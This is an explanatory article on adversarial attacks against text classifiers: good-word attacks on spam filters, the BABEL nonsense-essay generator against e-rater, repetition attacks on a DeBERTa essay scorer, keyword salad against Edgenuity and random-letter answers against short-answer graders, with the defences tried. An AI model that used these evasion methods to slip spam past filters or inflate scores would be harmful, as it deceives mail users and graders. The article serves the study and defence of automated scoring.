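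Stopping after the first few good words takes fewer tests but doesn't find the strongest ones. To rank them, the spammer also collects bad words by testing which ones get the barely legitimate message blocked. Adding a bad word to "cheap pills" moves it further from the threshold, so only the stronger good words can then move it back across. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

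| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, logistic regression | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

With feedback, adding 30 words gets half of the blocked spam past either filter, and nine words are enough against logistic regression. Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

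### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Logistic regression was better than naive Bayes at filtering ordinary mail, but a spammer who could search for good words needed fewer than a third as many to defeat it. This difference doesn't show in the average negative weights, which were about −0.023 in logistic regression and −0.024 in naive Bayes. But the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in logistic regression, against −0.13 in naive Bayes. In logistic regression, one word could provide nearly two thirds of the score change needed to get the median blocked message delivered.

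Giving a word a large weight doesn't hurt a filter on ordinary mail. If the word hardly ever appears in spam, relying on it heavily reduces errors until spammers find out about it. Naive Bayes is probably harder to fool with a single word because it crudely counts overlapping evidence several times. This puts typical spam far above the threshold, so each added word moves a message only a small part of the way down to it.

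This also explains why the ranking of the filters depends on the attack. Logistic regression was slightly harder to fool with guessed words, which are of middling strength, but an attacker who searches finds the strongest words.

Lowd and Meek tried penalizing large weights more heavily when training logistic regression. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. An even heavier penalty might have helped further while reducing accuracy on ordinary mail.

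### How close a spammer can get to the cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek (2005), describes a harder task. The spammer tries to get one particular message past the filter by adding or removing as few words as possible, knowing only whether the filter blocks each version.

One result looks reassuring for the filter's designer. For yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Suppose that three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any total above 12. The fourth word can change the verdict only if some of the others add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 11, no combination would add up to it, and the fourth word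 could never matter. Three words have only eight combinations, but every extra word doubles the number. The problem is hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

But the spammer doesn't need to know what every word does. In Lowd and Meek's method, the spammer starts with any message that gets through the filter and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam message. The spammer then undoes any unnecessary change and, where possible, replaces two changes with a single new one. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

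The proof is short in outline. Suppose the message has to lose G points and the cheapest disguise manages this with m changes. At least one of those changes must be worth G/m or more. Now suppose that the spammer's current disguise has more than 2m changes, all of them necessary. Leave one out, and the rest are worth less than G in total. There are still enough of them to make m separate pairs, so at least one pair is worth less than G/m. The single strong change can replace that pair, which means the search hasn't finished. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises have in common.)

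The number of test messages grows polynomially, no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, rather than doubling with each added feature, but it was still large in experiments on the Hotmail filters. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search against naive Bayes took 261,000 test messages and found a disguise with 23 changes, while the median search against logistic regression took 119,000 and found one with 10. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the searches to 25,000 and 10,000 messages, but the disguises grew to 34 and 12 changes. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

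These figures exclude the searches that failed at the first step, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression. In those runs, changing words in the message body never produced a pair of messages with one on each side of the boundary. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from other messages.

### Retraining

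Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only one that worked, which was to retrain the filter often so that overused good words stop counting as good. A filter could also look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers can hide good words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web. It could give random wrong verdicts to confuse the search for good words, but spammers can repeat each test and average the results.

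To test this, they added good words to the spam in 5,000 messages, retrained the filters with these messages included, and attacked the filters using another 5,000. Before retraining, an attack with the best words had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87% and the amount that logistic regression blocked by more than 99.9%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, whether or not the spam contained added words.

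Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and it was an easy test. The attacks on the retrained filters used the same word lists as the retraining data, so there was no held-out attack. Lowd and Meek also had to duplicate the modified messages to give them enough influence, and they chose the number of copies that gave the best test results. They assumed, "and hope!", that designers could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

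Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, examined retraining more closely. They sorted 36,674 emails by date, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. When they added 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batch, logistic regression caught 56.7% of the spam, down from 98.6%. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised the 56.7% by about a third. With 30 or more, the good words began to count as evidence of spam. But Jorgensen and colleagues point out that this retraining works only if spammers keep using the same words.

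Jorgensen and colleagues' alternative was a filter that stops good words from cancelling out bad ones. It sorts the words of each message into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, and blocks the message if any one group looks like spam. Added good words go into the legitimate-looking group, where they can't offset the words in the other groups. This filter caught 96.3% of spam before the attack and 92.7% after it, with no retraining on attacked messages. A simpler version, which split each message into a top and a bottom half, fell to 67.3% when the good words were added at the end of the message and to 50.6% when they were scattered through the text.

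*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) takes the idea further by allowing no negative weights, so adding a word can never lower a message's spam score. This probably makes the filter less accurate, since words typical of legitimate mail are useful evidence when senders aren't trying to fool it. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spam-like words alone, good words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam.

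None of this stops spammers from misspelling the bad words, a tactic Jorgensen and colleagues left out of their tests, or from avoiding text altogether. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their messages inside images in 2005 and later added random noise to the images to defeat programs that could read the text in them.

Good words still work against filters that rely on text. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded phishing emails heavily with harmless text and measured F1, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1. A word-based Bayesian filter scored 0.02, and a neural language model trained to detect phishing scored 0.73. Their own detector scored 0.96, compared with 0.97 on unpadded mail. It checks whether parts of the email match, such as the brand named in the text and the sender's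 domain, and padding doesn't affect whether they do. They did not test it against spammers who adapt to it by forging headers.

### Anticipating the next attack

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) return to Dalvi and colleagues' idea of training a filter against attacks that haven't happened yet. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, they use a game in which the designer chooses a filter and the spammer responds with the changes that best evade it. Solving the game gives a filter that already accounts for those changes.

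An imaginary spammer with no restrictions produces nonsense. In one example from Benfield and colleagues, the spam message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" becomes "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it", which evades the filter and keeps its meaning. A string of meaningless letters evades the filter even better, so the unrestricted spammer chooses that, and the designer ends up preparing for attacks that nobody would send. Dalvi and colleagues had avoided this by penalizing the spammer for each change. Benfield and colleagues instead require each altered message to stay similar to the original. They measure similarity by the angle between the lists of numbers that the language model BERT produces for the two messages.

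The filters were trained on the earliest 2,000 emails in a collection that runs from 1993 to 2006 and tested on later years. An ordinary logistic regression filter generally got worse over time. The filter trained against the restricted spammer beat it in every year, and again on fake Amazon reviews. Its advantage over a filter trained against an unrestricted spammer was smaller, but its results varied much less from one training run to another. Loosening the restriction made the results worse.

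The comparison by year shows the best settings for each year, which a designer could not have known in advance. The spammer in this game alters the lists of numbers without writing any emails, so nobody can read the altered messages to check that they are still spam.

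## Essay scoring and nonsense essays

Unlike a spammer, who can see which messages get through and try again, a student sitting an exam submits each essay once and gets no score until the test is over. Any attempt to fool the scorer therefore depends on what students and their teachers know about it beforehand. They can know a good deal about e-rater, the essay scorer made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), because ETS has published descriptions of the scorer's features.

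### What e-rater measured

E-rater reduces an essay to about a dozen measurements instead of giving every word its own weight. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from linear regression, which finds the values that bring the totals closest to the scores human readers gave a large set of essays. The score is still a weighted sum, so a high value on one measurement can make up for a low value on another.

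*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists e-rater's features. Three count errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and another checks prepositions and common word combinations. The others are named for broader qualities: organization, development, sentence variety, vocabulary sophistication and lexical complexity. A 2016 version added measures of overall grammaticality and coherence and, for essays based on supplied texts, a measure of how well the writer used them.

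The calculations are simpler than these names suggest. According to Perelman, vocabulary depends on how rare the words are, and lexical complexity on how many letters they have. Organization is the number of sections in the essay, which he equates with paragraphs, and development is their average length. Their product is the length of the essay, so a scorer that rewards both also rewards length.

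None of these features measures whether a claim is true or whether a conclusion follows. This makes little difference on ordinary essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises ETS's studies of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. In one study, a version of e-rater without any features specific to the question scored essays on general issues. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's, while a second human reader's scores correlated at 0.74. On essays criticising a short argument, the correlations were 0.76 for e-rater and 0.79 for the second reader.

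ETS began using e-rater on GRE essays in 2008, alongside human readers. Under the system Wendler and Bridgeman describe, a second human reads the essay if e-rater and the first reader disagree, and only human scores count towards the result. An ETS web page that Perelman quoted in 2020 instead describes averaging the human and machine scores when they closely agree. An essay that fools the automated scorer distorts the result more under the second system, and even more in a test with no human reader.

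### Experts try to stump e-rater

Before adopting its essay scorer, e-rater, ETS invited people to try to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. The writers received a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for, but they could not submit drafts to see how their scores changed.

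Each writer received two essay questions. For each question, they were to write one essay that the machine would score too high and one that it would score too low, and explain why. Some writers didn't complete the set, and the study collected 63 essays. Two trained readers scored the essays without knowing whether each was meant to score too high or too low.

On a scale of 1 to 6, the two readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the trick essays. E-rater came within a point of a reader on only about 65%. In a companion study of ordinary essays by prospective graduate students, also summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, the figures were 99% for the two readers and 93% for e-rater and a reader. Agreement on the trick essays was therefore slightly lower between readers and much lower between e-rater and a reader.

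Writers who aimed for an inflated score succeeded in 26 of 30 cases, and those who aimed for an unfairly low score succeeded in 10 of 24. These counts include half-point gaps between e-rater and the readers' average, which mean little because they appear whenever e-rater agrees with one reader and the other is a point away. If only gaps of a full point or more are counted, writers succeeded in 20 of the 30 attempts at inflated scores and 6 of the 24 attempts at low ones. Three of the inflated scores were at least three points too high.

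Some of the inflation may not have come from the tricks. In the companion study, e-rater gave very high and very low scores less often than human readers did. A scorer like that will overrate most terrible essays, including ones not written to fool it.

The most successful trick was to write some paragraphs and repeat them several times. It also worked well to repeat one paragraph with a slightly different opening, a few new key words and the remaining sentences in a different order. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, reports that the essays e-rater underrated contained subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. These are false rejects, like the plain correct answer about ice, whose writer made the point without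 the expected words.

ETS responded by adding flags for repetition and for essays that share little vocabulary with the question. Flagged essays go to human readers. The flags stop these particular tricks, but e-rater scores unflagged essays as it did before.

### An essay generator that needs only keywords

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built a program that could not write well, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL). They wanted to rule out one possible explanation for the 2001 study's results, that experts fooled e-rater because they wrote well. They met once a week and finished the program in four weeks.

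The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL assembles sentences at random from a grammar, a set of rules for which kinds of word or phrase can follow one another. Cahill and colleagues trace BABEL to the Dada Engine, an earlier random text generator, but note that nobody has described in detail how BABEL works. In its output, stock frames such as "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" recur from essay to essay, with some gaps filled by the keywords or related words and others by long, rare words. Given "snow" and "holidays", the program produced the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

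Perelman's group based the design largely on e-rater's published features. Rare words raise the vocabulary measurement, long words raise lexical complexity, and the stock frames supply transitions and varied sentences without spelling mistakes. Most of the essays were about 500 words long because some of the other scorers limited the length. The group made longer essays for e-rater, which accepted up to 1,000 words, by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

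They tried BABEL on four scorers: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Perelman reports high scores from all four but gives individual results only for e-rater. Pearson, which makes a rival scorer, had refused him access in 2012.

The e-rater scores came from a GRE practice website, where e-rater scored essays without a human reader. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 of these scores. Sixteen essays received a 6, the top score, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. The website's feedback described some of the nonsense essays as taking "a clear and insightful position". The website rejected another essay, of 1,071 words, as too long.

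The word counts in Perelman's list make it possible to look at length separately:

| Length of BABEL essay | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 words | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 to 949 words | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 950 words or more | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The longer essays were no more meaningful than the shorter ones, so a careful reader would have no reason to prefer them. Length is a natural shortcut feature for an essay scorer because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. Perelman cites the opposite error, reported by Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, in which several early scorers gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

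Perelman's longer essays were usually two essays combined, so they had more paragraphs as well as more words. Scores still rose with the amount of nonsense.

### A detector built from the same features

Cahill and Flor, of ETS, and Chodorow, of Hunter College, repeated the attack on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions, 20 from each of five writing tasks in high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, with its extra features, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks. Scores barely changed on the fourth task and did not change on the fifth, which asked for a summary comparing two sources. Cahill and colleagues say the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

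They then trained a separate classifier to recognise BABEL essays. It used e-rater's existing features but combined them in a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an essay through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The forest gives the essay the classification that most of the trees reached. The genuine essays in the training data had received e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays, so the detector could not succeed simply by flagging high scores.

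On test data, the detector correctly identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 genuine ones. It used features that had failed to produce sensible scores when combined in a weighted sum, which keeps adding points for a feature even when its value is implausibly high. For example, if a scorer adds up points for vocabulary, length and coherence, a good student essay might get 3 for each, or 9 in total. A nonsense essay with 5 for vocabulary, 4 for length and 0 for coherence also gets 9. But if no student has ever got more than 4 for vocabulary, a decision tree can catch the nonsense essay by checking that score alone.

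Cahill and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature in the two sets of essays to see which features distinguished the BABEL essays. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the five tasks.

| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
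| Overall grammaticality | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Mechanics | 0.21 | 0.37 |

A human reader would reject a BABEL essay because it makes no sense, but the feature meant to measure coherence separated the two sets poorly on most tasks, while vocabulary separated them perfectly. The detector could therefore identify BABEL essays by their abnormal number of rare words, without any information about whether an essay made sense.

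A detector for use in real exams also has to avoid flagging genuine essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from actual tests, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. That total comes from their table; the 76 in their abstract is the number for one task. Human readers had already judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest score, and given the remaining essay a 2. Sending these to another reader would have added very little work.

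### Testing the two arguments

The BABEL scores prove that an essay can get top marks from e-rater without meaning anything. Perelman concludes that e-rater fails to measure writing in any reasonable sense, but the BABEL scores don't show that its marks are uninformative about the writing of people who are trying to make sense. The companion study to *Stumping E-Rater* compared GRE essay scores with trained readers' grades for undergraduate coursework by the same people. The correlation was 0.24 for e-rater and 0.31 for a single human reader. Both are modest, but e-rater's features do predict something about writing ability, as long as writers aren't producing those features for their own sake.

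Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem nobody had, because students can't run BABEL in an exam room and the program was meant only to expose what the scorer rewards. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to produce such text in a test. They also accept that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable writing would be harder to detect.

This objection is sound, but it also limits what BABEL shows about exams. If students cannot produce essays like BABEL's, the high scores don't show how much a student could gain by padding an essay or memorising impressive words. Perelman says that the detector will "almost certainly" miss students who use these strategies, but he did not test this.

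The direct evidence on this is thin. ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Evidence from real exams is more suggestive. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did, a gap that did not appear in Taiwan or other Asian countries. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who thought coaching schools might be responsible, because they have students memorise long passages that are grammatical but somewhat off topic. A later ETS analysis also attributed the gap to e-rater being too lenient about grammatical errors and giving too much credit for length. This does not prove that coaching caused the gap, but the gap is what one would expect if students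 had learned to include the features e-rater measures.

The detector does not fix that problem. The nonsense essays used to train and test it came from the same generator, BABEL, so its perfect accuracy applies only to BABEL essays. It might miss essays from a generator that used common words. The scorer would still give a flagged essay the same inflated score, and the flag only stops that score from being used. This is a sensible precaution if a human reader then scores the essay, but it is not evidence that the scores of unflagged essays have improved.

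The new features in the 2016 version were meant as an actual repair, and they lowered some scores. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. They represented each word as a list of numbers and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words. In four tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive student essays. In the summary task, the two groups overlapped considerably. The average would not measure meaning even if it separated the groups perfectly, because it ignores word order. Shuffling a sensible essay into gibberish would not change the average.

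### Repetition still works on a neural scorer

Newer essay scorers use neural language models that process words in context, which removes the most obvious limitation of word counting. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested such a scorer at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on 15,528 persuasive essays by American school students, with human scores from 1 to 6. Its scores agreed very closely with the human scores on 10,356 other essays, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.87.

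They then altered the test essays in seven ways and measured the average change in the machine's score.

| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Add ten words typical of strong essays | −0.09 |
| Add ten words typical of weak essays | −0.13 |
| Add a pompous paragraph about nothing | −0.05 |
| Repeat the whole essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the whole essay twice | +1.28 |
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |
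| Shuffle the passages between line breaks | −0.06 |

To find words typical of strong essays, Ravindran and Choi divided the training essays into those scored 4 to 6 and those scored 1 to 3. They ranked each word by its log-odds ratio between the two groups, which is essentially its naive Bayes weight. They then picked ten words at random from the top 100, such as "theatre" and "extracurriculars", and added them to the end of each essay. A naive Bayes scorer would have raised the score for any of these words that the essay did not already contain. DeBERTa's scores did not rise on average, so it was not simply adding up word weights of this kind. Words typical of weak essays, most of them misspellings, had a similarly small effect. But the choice of words was a guess based on the training data, and searching for the words that most affect this model might have worked better.

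Shuffling all the words lowered an essay's score by 2.10 points on average, and by over four points if human readers had given it a 6. A bag-of-words scorer would not have changed any of these scores, so DeBERTa must use word order, at least over short distances.

The classifier seems to make much less use of the order of larger parts. Shuffling the passages separated by line breaks left sentences intact but should have disrupted the argument, and scores fell by only 0.06. This is limited evidence, because an essay with no line breaks would not have changed at all, and some school essays may consist of points that work in almost any order. Nobody rescored the altered essays by hand, so the study does not show how large the drop should have been.

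The gains from repetition are harder to justify, because repeating an essay adds no ideas. In 2001, human readers had given very low marks to essays that repeated whole paragraphs. Yet when essays were doubled, nearly 80% rose by at least one point after rounding. When they were tripled, half gained one point and another 40% gained two. Essays in the middle of the scale, where one point is most likely to decide whether a student passes, gained the most. A classifier that records only which words occur would have given each doubled essay the same score as the original. Although DeBERTa is sensitive to context, it had learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Language models used as judges can also favour longer answers.

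Ravindran and Choi describe the study as preliminary. It covers one model trained on one collection of essays, and they chose the ten added words and the one pompous paragraph by intuition. A simple check for repeated text would also catch their most successful attack, much as e-rater's flags caught similar text years earlier.

### Too much change and too little

*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for these two failures. A scorer is overstable if large changes to an essay hardly affect its score, and oversensitive if a small change affects it a great deal. DeBERTa's insensitivity to the order of passages looks like overstability. Its response to repetition is closer to oversensitivity, but the fit is loose because doubling an essay changes a lot of text without adding any content.

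Singla and colleagues studied three neural scorers, one of them based on BERT, using student essays on eight questions. To find out which words produced a score, they used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input b, moves gradually to the actual essay x, and tracks how strongly the score F responds to each part of the input along the way:

contribution of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x

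The contributions add up to the difference between the essay's score and the blank input's score. For a linear classifier, ∂F/∂xᵢ is always wᵢ, so with a blank input of zeros, each word's contribution is its weight if the word is present. For a neural network, the method therefore produces something like a list of word weights, but the list can differ between essays.

They then deleted the words that contributed least. With a quarter of the words in each essay gone, the BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human scores. For another scorer, deleting 40% of the words changed the score by less than 1%. The scorers had been relying on a fraction of the words. A human reader would have marked the shortened essays down, because the remaining text was often ungrammatical.

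By contrast, adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50%. The words that did this tended to occur in training essays with a particular score, which makes them shortcut features. Both failures can be explained by a scorer relying on a few features that happened to predict the human scores, since changing those features will then have too much effect and changing anything else will have too little. For DeBERTa, the evidence suggests that length was one of those features and that the order of passages had little value for predicting scores.

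Singla and colleagues go further and say that their neural scorers behave like bag-of-words models. The deletions alone can't establish this, because the remaining words stay in their original order. DeBERTa's large drop on shuffled words also shows that not every neural scorer behaves this way. Singla and colleagues' three-word additions are not directly comparable with Ravindran and Choi's ten, because they used words chosen for their effect on the scorer and tested different models and essays.

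Singla and colleagues built detectors for both kinds of altered essay, with accuracy above 90% in most cases. Like the BABEL detector, these flag suspicious essays without changing the scorer. Ravindran and Choi suggest correcting scores for length or using adversarial training, but tried neither. A filter for repeated text would not stop a student from padding an essay with new sentences. Ravindran and Choi's one pompous paragraph, only three sentences long, gained no points, and they did not test how much new padding it would take to gain one.

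## Short-answer grading, keyword lists and random letters

Short-answer grading is a narrower task than essay scoring. The grader decides whether a few sentences contain the right content, and teachers usually want it to overlook bad spelling and grammar. An obvious method is to look for words that a correct answer should contain.

Edgenuity, an American online teaching platform, did this. More than 20,000 schools were using it six months into the Covid pandemic, though short answers were only a small part of the work, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* describes how Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, worked out the grading. Her son had just started junior high school, and his first short-answer history homework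 received 50 out of 100 within seconds. She tried other responses and found a method that worked: "Two full sentences, followed by a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords." Her son then got 100% on every assignment.

According to the company's website, answers to some questions got 100% if they contained at least one expected keyword and 0% if they contained none. A reader's comment under Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) quotes a second rule, which gave answers to other questions a percentage based on the number of keywords. The grade of 50 may have come from the second rule, since the first allows only 0 or 100 on a single question.

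Pupils could infer most of this without seeing it. A grade that arrives in seconds can't have come from a teacher, and full marks for a list of words show that the words don't have to form sentences. Pupils couldn't tell which words counted, but they didn't need to, because under both rules keywords can raise a grade and no word can lower it. A pupil could therefore list every term in the chapter without risk, whereas spammers who padded their messages with random dictionary words had made them look more like spam.

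According to Techdirt, Simmons's son took his keywords from the article or video behind the question. Other pupils copied the question into the answer box and got full marks, presumably because it contained a keyword. The two full sentences in Simmons's recipe earned marks only if they also contained a keyword, though they might have reassured a teacher who glanced at the answer. Teachers could review the grades, but pupils complained that teachers didn't seem to. The all-or-nothing rule also causes false rejects, because a correct answer in unexpected words gets zero.

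### How many points the tricks are worth

Press reports about a few pupils can't show how much such tricks raise scores on other graders. ETS researchers had already measured this. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) simulated cheating against publicly available scoring programs from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent that Higgins and Heilman filed with three colleagues in 2014, gives figures for a test of this kind.

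That test covered three scoring programs and ten questions. The researchers altered real answers by repeating them once or twice more, adding 15 or 30 words from the question, or adding up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary, and they also combined these tricks. They then subtracted the average score of the original answers from that of the altered ones. The tricks did not improve the content of the answers, so any gain was undeserved.

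With the best combination for each question, one program's average score rose by more than a point on four of the ten questions. These were probably the ASAP questions, in which case all four are marked from 0 to 2 and the gain was more than half the scale. Adding two extra copies of the answer raised that program's score by only 0.18 points, and the others' by less. All three programs gave some extra credit for words copied from the question.

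The largest gains overstate what a pupil could expect. For each question, the researchers picked the best of 54 combinations, including one that changed nothing, after seeing the scores, whereas a pupil taking the test once would have to guess which one to use.

### Answers that had to be wrong

The ETS researchers padded real answers, many of which already deserved some marks. In *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated answers that deserved no marks. They used the ten ASAP questions, which cover biology, chemistry, physics and English and have a top score of 2 or 3. They had about 17,000 student answers for training and 5,224 for testing.

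They trained two graders. The first was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between answers with different scores. Its features were the answer's length, the 10,000 most common sequences of two to five letters, and the 10,000 most common sequences of one to five words. The second was a recurrent neural network, which processes an answer word by word in both directions. It represents each word by two lists of numbers, one learned from a large body of text and one computed from the word's letters.

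The table shows how Ding and colleagues generated the answers. The examples come from a question about how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons.

| Kind of answer | How the program produced it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | Drew letters and spaces with equal probability | fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter |
| Random words | Drew words with equal probability from a general English vocabulary | footage flubbed birthplace parry's cicadas |
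| Letter sequences | Drew runs of one to five letters, common runs more often | nothke fthon thechaney adas eatats |
| Word sequences | Drew runs of one to five words, common runs more often | swallow one they are australia because almost |
| Noun list | Drew nouns from the question's materials and student answers | koala eucalyptus python America need fact |
| Shuffled answer | Put the words of a correct student answer in random order | bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need |
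| Fluent text | Had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the opening words of a student answer | So the panda has to eat bamboo |

The letter and word sequences came either from the Brown Corpus, a million words of general English, or from student answers to the same question. With five sequence lengths, this makes 25 kinds of answer, and Ding and colleagues generated 1,000 of each.

With so many answers to judge, Ding and colleagues relied on the method of generation to guarantee that each one was wrong. The usual attacks on text classifiers would not have worked, because they misspell words or swap in synonyms while preserving the meaning, so a correct answer stays correct and the grader is right to accept it. In a pilot, the researchers tried ordinary text generation, in which a program chose each word based on the words before it, using patterns from student answers, but many of the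 results were correct. They therefore drew each sequence without regard to the previous one. They also restricted the lists of content words to nouns, because a list with verbs and adjectives might have made sense by accident.

The guarantee is weakest for shuffled answers. A lenient teacher might work out what a pupil meant by "bamboo Pandas eat like to" and give a mark, but Ding and colleagues say a grader should reject it. They counted any score above zero as an acceptance, so a grader that gave partial credit for such an answer failed the test.

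### Why random letters earned marks

On average, the support vector machine rejected about 77% of the generated answers and the network only 53%. Both graders accepted more answers made from the students' vocabulary than answers made from general English. Letter sequences taken from student answers were also accepted more often as they got longer, probably because longer sequences contain more whole words. The support vector machine did worst on shuffled answers, which keep every word of a correct answer. Its word sequences can reflect a change of order, unlike the single words in the ice example, but the unchanged words and letters still count in the answer's favour.

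Random letters should have been the easiest kind of response to reject. They were not a serious problem on most questions, but the support vector machine accepted more than 90% of them on one chemistry question, and the network did the same on the physics question. The support vector machine graded "nswvtnvakgxpm", the string in the paper's title, as fully correct. Ding and colleagues found that the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" were responsible. The first two occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation", which students probably used in correct answers, and "kg" is the abbreviation for kilogram.

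A long random string will contain some useful character pairs by chance. With 26 letters and a space there are 729 possible pairs, so a string of 250 characters has about a 29% chance of containing any particular pair, and nearly a two-thirds chance of containing at least one of these three. Students who write "kg" have usually measured or calculated something, so the pair is a reasonable shortcut feature as long as every answer comes from a student attempting the question.

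The graders counted letter pairs to recognise misspelt words, but this also lets random letters pass. "Bambboo", for example, contains all five letter pairs of "bamboo" (ba, am, mb, bo and oo) and one extra, so a grader that counts letter pairs still recognises it. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which such graders performed about as well when up to half the words in each answer were misspelt.

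### Better agreement with markers, worse rejection of nonsense

The network graded real answers better than the support vector machine by the usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa, scoring 0.77 against 0.67. The network's score was still respectable years later. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists average kappas of 0.75 for BERT, 0.80 for a combination of several language models and 0.87 for two human markers on the same ten questions.

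These scores are consistent with the rejection rates because they cover only answers that students wrote in earnest. Students who use the right vocabulary in such answers usually have some understanding, so a grader that extracts more information from the vocabulary agrees better with the markers.

The network may have been worse at rejecting nonsense partly because it converts any string into numbers, which may resemble those of a useful word, whereas the support vector machine ignores any sequence that isn't on its fixed lists. The network also summarises an answer by keeping the highest value of each internal measurement across the text, so one word that scores highly can have a large effect whatever surrounds it. Finally, its output is a single number on a continuous scale, and an answer gets zero only if that number is close to the bottom, so an unfamiliar string that lands in the middle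 gets partial credit.

Ding and colleagues tested only part of this. When they removed the network's letter-based input, it rejected about 15% more of the answers made from letter sequences and random words but remained vulnerable to most other kinds, so that input was only part of the problem.

### Repairs and their cost to real students

Ding and colleagues tried three changes to the support vector machine and two filters that would send suspicious answers to a teacher before grading.

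| Repair | Effect on generated answers | Cost to real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove letter sequences and single words | Rejects all answers of most kinds, but accepts some (under 40%) of those made from word sequences | Shuts out answers with many spelling mistakes |
| Add grammatical relations between words | Rejection rises by less than 2% | Greater loss of agreement than from training on shuffled answers |
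| Add shuffled answers to the training data | Rejects most answers | Smallest loss of agreement among the first three repairs |
| Filter by share of non-words | Works well, mainly against strings of letters | Stops about 3.6% of real answers |
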